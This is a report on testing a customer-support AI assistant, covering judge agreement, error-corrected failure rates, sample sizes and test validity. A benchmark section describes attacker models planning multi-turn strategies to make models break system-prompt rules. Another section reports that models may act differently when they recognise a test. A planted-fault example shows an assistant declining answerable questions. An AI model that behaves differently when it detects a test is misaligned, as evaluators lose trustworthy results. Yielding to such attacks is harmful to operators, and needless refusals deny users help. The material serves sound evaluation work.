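Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. If 95% of replies pass, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time without catching a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. For the grader that passes everything, *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, or 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

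The support company's judge agrees with people on 184 of the 200 replies, or 92%. The judge and the people each fail 20% of the replies, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68, and kappa is 0.75. If only 5% of the replies were failures, the same judge with the same error rates would agree with people on 94% of them, but kappa would be 0.55. This makes kappa hard to compare between samples, so the company should publish the two error rates with it.

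Norman and colleagues found that agreement was much higher than kappa for every judge they tested on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and 85% agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people rated as ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

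A judge's result on one public benchmark may not carry over to another task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers. Testing a judge against the support company's own labels is a better guide to how it will handle the company's help pages.

Agreement between the human reviewers also needs checking. If the company's two reviewers often disagreed, some of the judge's apparent errors would be disputes about the rule. Three experts who listed the errors in *SAGE*'s low-scored replies had a multi-rater kappa of 0.85.

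### Correcting a reported failure rate

Once the company knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. The judge flags some real failures and some good replies. If *f* is the true failure rate, then

reported rate = 0.80 × *f* + 0.05 × (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (reported rate − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

If the judge flags 12% of replies as failures, the estimated true failure rate is 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 replies, that means about 93 failures, of which the judge flags 75. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 907 good replies, for a total of 120.

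At a reported rate of 4%, the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible. This judge would flag about 5% of replies even if every one were good, so it can't measure rates this low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaces negative values with 0, but the company shouldn't read a 0 as proof that there are no failures. The company could have a person read all 40 flagged replies in each 1,000, along with a random sample of the rest.

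When failures are rare, false alarms distort the reported failure rate more than missed failures do. If 1% of replies failed, and a judge caught 80% of them but also flagged 5% of the good replies, the reported rate would be 5.75%. Catching every failure would only change that to 5.95%, while reducing false alarms to 1% would lower it to about 1.8%.

The failure rate corrected with the Rogan–Gladen estimator also has a margin of error, because the two error rates come from a limited number of labels. With 1,000 graded replies and the 200 labels in the table, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% for the true failure rate. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so the best way to narrow it is to label more good replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad replies first, then using the results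 to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, it takes about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, however many replies the judge grades.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a poor judge makes the correction unstable. Suppose a judge catches 40% of failures and flags 30% of good replies. The formula then divides by the difference between those rates, 0.10, so a one-point change in the reported rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge better than random guessing, meaning one more likely to flag a failure than a good reply.

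The error rates also have to apply to the replies being graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. In a labelled sample, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. That sample contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews, so the researchers had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs. The support company makes a similar assumption if it changes models and keeps using the judge's old error rates. The new model may make subtler mistakes, and the judge may miss more of them.

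### When the criteria change during grading

Even careful labels can become outdated, because reading replies changes people's views of what counts as a failure. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". The nine practitioners in their study mostly graded outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to find up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and describe each one.

Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most entities were. Participants also interpreted a ban on hashtags differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which only looked for "#" and so suited only the second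 participant.

The study was small and each session was short, so it can't show how much drift changes a pass rate. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled people's criteria, because the criteria depended partly on the outputs people had seen, and a new model produces new outputs. They conclude that nobody can fully define the criteria before grading begins. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first.

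Adding a criterion for a newly discovered failure improves a test, but relaxing one because the model often breaks it may only make the model look better. Before relaxing a criterion, the support company should ask whether customers would be content with the replies that would then pass.

A model judge can misfile faults when its criteria aren't updated to cover them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, and half of them, such as losing track of what was in the cart, fitted none of these categories. In 220 test conversations, the judge still wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations, but it filed 113 of them under brand voice.

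None of the notes blocked a release, because the release check didn't use the judge's scores. It covered only crashes and a few predefined errors, and it reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula can't be used on such a result, because a check that never flags anything has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

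The support company dates each version of its criteria and relabels its old replies whenever a criterion changes. Suppose a reviewer notices a reply that places the reminders "near the top" of the Settings menu, a detail the help page doesn't mention. The reviewers had been passing replies with such details but now decide to fail them. If this turns six of the 152 replies that both the reviewers and the judge had passed into failures, the judge's catch rate falls from 80% (32 of 40 failures) to about 70% (32 of 46), although none of its verdicts has changed.

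## How many cases and repeat runs a comparison needs

Even with a perfect grader, the support company could get a different pass rate without changing its product. A different set of cases might have been easier or harder. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in the replies, but not the effect of which cases the company chose, because every run uses the same ones.

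Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this distinction into model evaluation from the statistics of experiments. The paper treats a suite's cases as a random draw from a much larger set that the tester could have written. If each of *n* cases runs *K* times, the variance of the measured pass rate is

variance = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*B* is the variance between cases, which is large when some cases nearly always pass and others nearly always fail. *W* is the variance within a case, which is large when repeat runs of the same case often get different verdicts. Adding cases reduces the whole expression, while adding runs reduces only *W*/*K*.

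Repeat runs can help more with one suite than with another that has the same pass rate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, describes two benchmark tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic questions, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less from question to question, so repeat runs would help more there.

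Lowering the temperature also makes verdicts more repeatable, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of passing each question in a true-or-false set ranges evenly from one in three to certainty, averaging 67%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always passes the questions where its chance was above 50% and always fails the others. Its score rises to 75%, which is higher than users would get at the original temperature.

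### What a small suite can show

Suppose a suite has 20 cases run once each, like the one Young and colleagues used, and a model passes 18. The usual 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of samples) is the pass rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. Here it runs from 77% to 103%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If the model passed all 20 cases, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 cases are enough to determine the true rate exactly.

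The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval is about 70% to 97% for 18 passes in 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 in 20. The support company has 40 cases for each failure, and 36 passes in 40 still gives an interval of 77% to 96%. With 360 passes in 400, the interval narrows to 87% to 93%.

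Miller recommends the usual formula for confidence intervals, which works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated smaller benchmarks and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for suites of 15 to 100 cases. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the results, because they were too narrow in most of the simulations.

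A model can pass every case in a small suite even if its true failure rate is substantial. The support company has 30 cases meant to provoke hallucination. If the true failure rate on such cases were 10%, all 30 would still pass about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so a run without failures can't rule out a rate of nearly 10%. When no case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 cases without a failure.

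These figures assume that the cases are independent. Ten rewordings of the question about late fees tend to pass or fail together, so they give less information than ten separate questions. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error.

### Why repeats are not new cases

A company with 30 cases might run each one 10 times and report a pass rate "from 300 responses". How much these responses are worth depends on the within-case correlation, ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*), which is 1 if each case always gets the same verdict and 0 if all cases have the same chance of passing. The equivalent number of independent responses is

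*nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a company runs 30 cases 10 times each, and results from the same case have a correlation of 0.6. The effective sample size is the 300 responses divided by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6, or 6.4, which gives about 47 independent responses. Even an unlimited number of runs would be equivalent to only 30/0.6, or 50, independent responses, whereas 60 different cases run once each would count as 60. If the pass rate is 90%, treating the 300 responses as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the correct margin is nearly 9. The company can avoid this mistake by averaging each case's runs into one score and calculating the confidence interval from the 30 scores.

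Correlations this high are common. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Intervals that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been. No number of repeats could have narrowed the correct intervals by more than 23%. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, and a product that runs at 1.0 would probably gain more from repeats.

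The correlation also depends on the model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions ten times for each of 340 people they were simulating. The correlation between runs was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on another. Rerunning a model judge on the same reply adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item were worth between one and two independent ratings.

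Repeats can still be a good use of money, because a new case takes staff time and a repeat doesn't. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per case that yields the most precision for a given budget:

*K* = √((*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new case / cost of a run))

With a correlation of 0.6, *W*/*B* is 0.67. If a new case costs the support company as much as 25 graded runs, the best number of runs per case is about four. The company can estimate the correlation from a pilot with two or three runs per case.

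Repeats are most useful when the company wants to know only how the model does on these particular cases. NIST calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. The choice of cases adds no random error to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so enough repeats can make the estimate as precise as the company likes. To estimate how likely a customer's next question is to get a good answer, the company needs more cases, and they have to resemble what customers ask, which most of its current 120 don't.

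### Comparing two versions

Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 87% after a change to the prompt. To plan a test that would detect such a fall, the company chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and a power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For 80% power, the number of cases is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. *d* is the fall (0.03), and *V* is a variance that depends on the design. If the two versions answer different cases, *V* is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.203, and each version needs about 1,770 cases.

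Using the same cases for both versions removes much of the chance variation, because neither version can get an easier set. Suppose 4% of the cases change from pass to fail and 1% change from fail to pass. *V* is then 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.03², or 0.049, and about 430 cases are enough. This helps less when verdicts are unstable. If 10% changed to fail and 7% to pass, the pass rate would still fall by 3 points, but the company would need about 1,470 cases.

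The company analyses the results with McNemar's test, which counts only the cases whose verdict changed. Suppose that 7 of its 120 cases pass with the old prompt and fail with the new one, while 2 do the reverse. If the prompts were equally good, each of these nine changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 7–2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time, so this result could easily be chance. For small suites, Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 11% here.

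Under the mid-p test, the smallest significant drop is five cases changing from pass to fail with none improving. A single run of the company's suite could therefore never show a significant drop of about 3%, the size that Anthropic's first tests of its length limits missed.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the new prompt is safe. In the 7–2 example, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 1. The company can decide beforehand on the largest fall it would accept, such as 5 points, and release the new prompt only if the interval excludes a larger fall. With a 5-point limit, it would need more evidence before releasing this prompt.

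Repeat runs help much more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single pass rate. A question that is hard for both versions lowers both scores equally and cancels out of the difference, so much of the remaining noise is random variation in the replies, which repeat runs average out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many benchmarks. On a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be significant when the analysis ignored pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeats.

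If two-thirds of the variance in the 430-case example came from random differences between replies to the same case, running every case five times under each prompt would reduce the number of cases needed to about 200. The reduction depends on temperature. On another coding benchmark, Wang found that these random differences contributed more variance than the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

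A paired comparison is fair only if the same grader judges both versions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, calls for the same criteria and graders whenever a tester compares versions. Even then, a judge may make more mistakes on one version's replies than on the other's. Arawjo shows a case where a judge in "substantial agreement" with people would have produced a highly significant but false difference.

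The NAAIMES guidance also advises testers to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing the number of items and trials. NIST published a draft on benchmark practice in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary and addresses companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

### When to run the suite and what blocks a release

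The support company runs the full suite whenever it edits the system prompt or plans to switch models. It also needs to run the suite when the provider updates the model or its default settings, which may happen without notice. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, quotes the view that providers should report what changed, when, and who was affected. The company can't rely on getting such reports, so it also runs the suite every week. It keeps every reply and verdict because the old model may no longer be available for a paired comparison after an update.

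Before seeing any results, the company divides the possible failures into two groups. One confirmed false statement about refunds or deleting records blocks the release, whatever the overall pass rate, and so does one confirmed omission of the warning about deleted invoices. Other failures, such as a reply of 64 words, count towards a pass rate, and they block the release only if the company can't rule out a fall of more than 5 points in that rate.

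The company runs each of its 20 blocking cases 10 times. The model judge has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it would flag about ten of the 200 replies even if all were good. A person therefore reads every flagged reply before it blocks anything.

### Cases that pass only sometimes

Some cases fail on one run and pass on the next. Rerunning such a case until it passes hides the problem, because a case that passes 60% of the time has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three runs. Customers get one reply each, so four in ten would see the failure. For ordinary cases, the company records the share of runs that pass and compares the two versions' averages.

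For a blocking case, even an occasional failure is a fault. If the model invents a way to recover deleted invoices in 2% of replies, ten runs have only an 18% chance of including such a reply, and the company would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. Here each repeat does count as new evidence, because the company wants to know how the model handles one particular question. It can't run every case 150 times, but it can do so for the few where a failure would do the most harm.

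Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the within-case correlation next to accuracy, which would make unstable results easier to spot. They also argue that a gain in accuracy from replacing a component is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. A developer who follows this rule can reject a clear improvement. For example, if a version that always passes half the cases and always fails the rest is replaced by one that passes every case 95% of the time, accuracy rises from 50% to 95% but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.

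### Avoiding false alarms

The more comparisons a company makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look like a regression by chance. The support company tracks six pass rates, one for the provoking cases and one for the controls in each of its three groups. If it tests each at the 5% level, it has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Even one test a week would produce two or three false alarms a year.

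The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the six would need a p-value below about 0.8%. This makes real regressions harder to detect. Arawjo considers the correction too strict when a tester compares several versions on the same cases, and recommends procedures that account for the shared cases.

The company instead chooses one main measure in advance, the share of replies that pass every check, and bases the release decision on that measure and the blocking cases. If one of the six pass rates falls sharply, someone reads the failed replies and reruns the comparison on fresh cases. A real regression should show up again, but a drop due to chance usually won't.

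### Gradual release and monitoring

The company first sends a random 5% of customers to the new prompt and keeps the old one ready. The two groups ask different questions, so the samples are separate and the comparison needs the larger numbers. The company waits until it has about 200 graded conversations per version, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, before it raises the share to 25%. Switching everyone requires about 1,770 per version, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 87%. A model judge can grade most of the conversations if the company applies the correction for the judge's errors.

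User complaints alone are an unreliable way to detect that a system has become worse. When users reported in March 2026 that Claude Code had declined, Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. The problems had three causes, which affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The support company therefore records the prompt version, model and settings with every conversation and avoids releasing two changes at once.

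It also reports live results separately for different kinds of conversation. This can expose faults like the Claude Code bug in resumed sessions, which got past code reviews and automated tests. If customers resumed 2% of the support company's conversations after a break and a similar bug made half of those fail, the overall pass rate would fall by only about one percentage point. A separate pass rate for resumed conversations would make the fault obvious after a few dozen replies.

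## Why the checks are hard to standardise and validate

Suppose the support company reports that its assistant passes 93% of its hallucination cases, and a competitor reports 97% for its assistant. A customer can't conclude that the competitor's assistant hallucinates less, because the competitor may have written easier cases or defined hallucination more narrowly. Standardising a test means ensuring that two teams would test the same behaviour and get comparable numbers, and validating it means checking whether the number reflects what the assistant does in use.

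Standardising a check doesn't make it valid, or vice versa. Two laboratories that run IFEval's programs can compare their scores, but the scores don't measure whether a model would invent a refund term. The support company's question about late fees resembles what its customers ask, but a camera manufacturer couldn't use it.

### The same name for different failures

Some suites count ignored instructions as hallucinations, as Alansari and Luqman do in their survey. If such a suite asked for a paragraph about the sky that avoids the word "sky", a response containing the word would count as a hallucination even if everything in it were true. The support company would count the same response as a broken constraint.

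How testers define hallucination can greatly change the rate they report. Suppose that six of 100 replies from the support assistant contain an unsupported claim, ten exceed the instructed word limit, and two do both. The company, which counts only unsupported claims, reports a hallucination rate of 6%. A tester who also counts ignored instructions would report 14% for the same replies.

Definitions of verbosity and of mishandled conflicting instructions also vary. Two published verbosity scales would give the same detailed reply different ratings, and a bare refusal can pass McCauley and colleagues' benchmark even though the support company would fail it.

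Agreeing on definitions wouldn't be enough to standardise the checks, since small changes in an instruction's wording moved pass rates by many points in WISE, and a hallucination detector's score depends on the benchmark. Two teams can also send identical cases to the same model and get different results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that replies can vary even at temperature 0, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Providers may also run the same model at lower numerical precision or accept less text as input, which can materially change what the model can do. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to record the provider as well as the model, and to try a few cases first and compare the results with published scores.

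### When products need opposite behaviour

A good reply in one product can be a failure in another. A law firm's public chat assistant may have to avoid giving legal advice, while a tool for the firm's own lawyers should analyse cases in depth. Most models readily improve students' essays, but a school may want an assistant that refuses to.

In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tried to use one method to test models against different sets of rules. They chose 30 industries from a US government list and had GPT-4.1 describe ten uses of a language model in each, then write a policy of allowed and prohibited behaviour for each of the 300 uses. They kept 1,100 prohibitions that a grader could check from the conversation alone. They excluded rules such as one that allows medical advice only with a physician's authorisation, because the conversation wouldn't show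 whether the physician had agreed.

Each model received the relevant policy in its system prompt and faced three kinds of test. In one, the user simply made a prohibited request. In another, the user made two to four allowed requests before the prohibited one. In the hardest, other models planned up to five strategies for getting the model to break the rule, each lasting up to seven turns. The table shows the failure rates:

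| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prohibited request | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Allowed requests, then a prohibited one | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Up to five planned strategies | 25.1% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 84.4% |

Conversation length alone made little difference except for Llama 3.1 8B, although Varshney and colleagues present the results as a contrast between single requests and longer conversations. The large increase in violations came with the planned strategies. Part of that increase comes from the counting rule, which treats a prohibition as broken if any of the five strategies succeeds. If each strategy independently had a 25% chance of success, 76% of prohibitions would be broken. The table also counts only the clearest violations, which the judge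 rated 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Including replies rated 4 would raise Llama 3.1 8B's rate for single requests from 3.9% to 12.4%.

GPT-4.1 wrote the policies, rated how realistic they were and judged the replies, so a misconception in that model could affect all three stages. In a small sample of GPT-4o's replies to the planned strategies, two people agreed with each other fairly well (kappa of 0.73) but less well with GPT-4.1 (0.51). The failure rate counts only broken prohibitions, so a model that refused every request would get 0%, the best possible score.

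The support company could use the procedure with its own rules and some controls. Its result still wouldn't be comparable with a law firm's, because a ban on tables may be much easier to follow than a ban on legal advice. A shared method lets outsiders understand how each company got its number, but they can compare the numbers only if the companies also test the same cases.

### Public cases and secret cases

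Shared test cases stop being unfamiliar once researchers publish them. Pyatkin and colleagues attributed models' trouble with IFBench's 58 new constraints to overfitting on familiar ones, although the new constraints may also be harder. They also released 29 other constraints for training, with programs that check them. They found that rewarding a model when these programs confirm that it has met a constraint significantly improves its instruction following. A high IFBench score in late 2026 may therefore reflect a general improvement, training on similar constraints, or both.

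*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on unfamiliar instructions, created by reversing habits that models learn in training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for things like code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, and deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and second on both benchmarks, but many other models changed rank between IFEval and Inverse IFEval. Doubao-Seed-1.6 rose from 12th to 6th, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 8th to 4th. The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning fell from 5th to 13th according to the paper's chart, though the paper's text gives 15th.

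Overfitting to familiar instructions isn't the only possible reason for these changes. Models generally did worse with reasoning off, and the new benchmark uses models as judges, while IFEval uses programs. The mix of questions also affects the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 4th to 9th, scored 33 on the English questions that asked for wrong answers and at least 63 on every other type. Those questions make up 186 of the 1,012. Following such instructions would be useful in a tool that writes wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz, but not for the support company, so a ranking that includes them may put the wrong model first for the company's purposes.

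Zhang and colleagues compare their benchmark to an IQ test, whose puzzles people rarely meet in daily life but which can still measure a general ability. They don't claim that the benchmark's instructions are useful in themselves. For the comparison to hold, models that do well on the benchmark should also do better on unusual requests from real users. The changed rankings show that the benchmark measures something different from IFEval, but they don't show that it predicts performance on those requests.

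Keeping test cases secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders could check the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because it is public. Grading errors had distorted its results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Where the answer key was wrong, a model that was confident and right looked overconfident. After the researchers restricted the test to verified tasks, almost every model appeared better at predicting its own success.

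Publishing a test's questions can distort scores even if no developer trains on them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so their methods gradually become fitted to it. A model with internet access might also find the published answers during the test, a shortcut NAAIMES advises testers to look for.

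One compromise is to publish some cases and keep others private, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience. Another is to have an independent body hold the test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the US standards institute would grade models on data that only it provides. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outsiders still have to trust the institute's cases, and a good result wouldn't show how a model behaves with the support company's prompt and help pages.

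When a test suite is private, model developers are unlikely to train on cases such as the support company's question about late fees, but nobody outside the company can check its 93% result. The company could let an important customer or an auditor read the held-out cases under a confidentiality agreement, then replace any that its developers learn about.

### What would show that a test is valid

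Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. It is hardly a concern for the rule "at most 60 words", because a word count measures exactly what the rule limits. It matters much more if a company calls the result a "helpfulness score", since a 40-word reply can pass the test and still be useless.

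Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine how well researchers support their claims about what benchmarks measure. They studied 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

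These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, the review gives operators good reason to look for evidence that a well-known test is valid before adopting it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that wide use doesn't make a benchmark valid or suitable for a particular context.

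A test can also accidentally measure a skill it wasn't meant to. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, which can be difficult for a model. If the support company required JSON in its hallucination cases, a model could correctly answer that the help pages don't cover late fees but fail because it left out a bracket. Unless the company tested formatting separately, it might mistake a formatting error for a hallucination.

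Expert review is the easiest evidence to collect. Staff who answer customers every day can read all 120 cases, mark questions no customer would ask and list missing subjects. They might notice that only two cases concern failed payments, although a quarter of live questions do. They can also check whether a pass rule would accept any reply they would be embarrassed to send. Their approval shows that the cases look sensible and cover the right subjects, but not that a model's results on them match its behaviour with customers.

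The company can also compare its suite with other tests. If two hallucination tests measure the same quality, they should usually rank versions of the assistant in the same order. Matching rankings can be misleading, though, because two tests that use the same faulty judge will tend to produce them. A hallucination score should also not depend mainly on an unrelated quality such as length, as it can when short answers score well only because they make fewer claims.

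The evidence for a rule is stronger if breaking it predicts what happens to customers. Suppose the company applies its rules to 400 live replies and records which customers contact staff about the same problem within a week. Of the 50 replies that left out a required item, 15 led to another contact (30%), compared with 35 of the 350 complete replies (10%). The completeness rule therefore seems to identify something that matters to customers. If replies over and under 60 words led to further contact equally often, the word limit would lack this support, though the company might keep it to spare customers from scrolling.

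Difficult questions could partly explain a result like this, because they may cause both an incomplete reply and a second contact. The company should therefore compare replies to similar questions. Complaints reveal too few invented answers to validate the hallucination cases. Staff would instead have to check a random sample of live replies and see whether the subjects with the most errors also have the most failed test cases.

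### Breaking the support assistant on purpose

The company can check its suite before a real fault appears by deliberately making a worse version of the assistant, running the usual tests and seeing whether the pass rate falls on the ones that should catch the change. Programmers check ordinary software tests in the same way, by planting errors in the code.

The company makes five faulty versions, each with one change. In the first, it deletes the 60-word limit. In the second, it changes "Never use a table" to "Avoid tables unless the customer asks for one", which matters in 12 of the 30 conflict cases. The third version adds "If the help pages don't cover a feature, suggest the most likely menu", and the fourth adds "If you are in any doubt, say that the help pages don't cover it". In the fifth, a software fault removes everything in the conversation except the customer's latest message.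 The table shows invented results:

| Version | Length cases passed, of 30 | Conflict cases passed, of 30 | Hallucination cases passed, of 30 | Controls passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 27 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| No word limit | 11 | 26 | 28 | 29 |
| Tables allowed on request | 27 | 16 | 28 | 29 |
| Guesses a menu | 27 | 27 | 9 | 28 |
| Abstains when in doubt | 25 | 26 | 30 | 20 |
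| Earlier messages removed | 27 | 27 | 28 | 29 |

The suite clearly detects the first three faults, and each one lowers the expected pass rate. The version that abstains when in doubt gets a perfect score on the hallucination cases, so without the controls the company would have considered it an improvement. Passes on the controls fall from 29 to 20 because this version declines questions that the help pages answer.

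The suite misses the last fault because nearly all its cases are single messages. In use, a customer might ask about payment reminders and then write "How do I turn them off?" The assistant would fail to link "them" to the reminders. The company needs to add cases with follow-up questions, and it learned this without any customer encountering the fault.

The pass rate can stay the same even if the suite works, because the altered version may be no worse than the original. If the company deleted the rule about making only supported claims, the model might still follow it, as models often did with unstated requirements in Yang and colleagues' study. Someone should therefore read a sample of replies from each altered version to confirm that it is worse.

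When the test suite misses a real fault, the company has to find out whether the test cases or the model judge is responsible. It can add one invented claim to each of 50 good replies and have the judge grade them. If the judge flags nearly all of the invented claims, it is probably sound and the cases didn't trigger the fault. If it misses many of them, the company has to improve the judge's instructions before new cases will help.

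The company should also try milder faults, because real regressions are often less obvious than a deleted rule. It could raise the word limit to 70, then 80, then 100, and note the limit at which the suite first detects a difference. With only 30 length cases, the suite may miss a small change even though the cases are well designed.

Planted faults are also limited because people tend to plant the ones they have already thought of. The company can ask someone who didn't write the cases to choose the faults, and it can reuse faults that have already occurred, such as its original 60-word prompt, which often made the assistant leave out necessary warnings.

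### When a model recognises a test

All evidence from test prompts depends on the model treating them like real ones. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently if something in the input suggests it is being tested. Some models generate text stating that they seem to be in a test, and the guidance advises testers to report this alongside the results. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and NAAIMES describes measuring this as an open line of research. It does not estimate how much such recognition changes pass rates.

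The support company's suite may contain obvious clues that it is a test, such as customers called "Test User 1" and email addresses ending in "example.com". The company can copy each case with ordinary names and addresses, keep the question the same and compare the pass rates. It shouldn't add spelling mistakes to only one copy, because they might make the question harder. A difference in pass rates would show that the clues affect the results. If the rates are the same, the model may still recognise both copies as tests, so the company also has to grade live replies.

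### What standards cover in late 2026

Standards could let buyers see whether two suppliers measured the same thing, and could save small operators from having to discover common mistakes for themselves. Princeton University cites the example of aviation, where aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service. The targets depend on how serious a failure would be.

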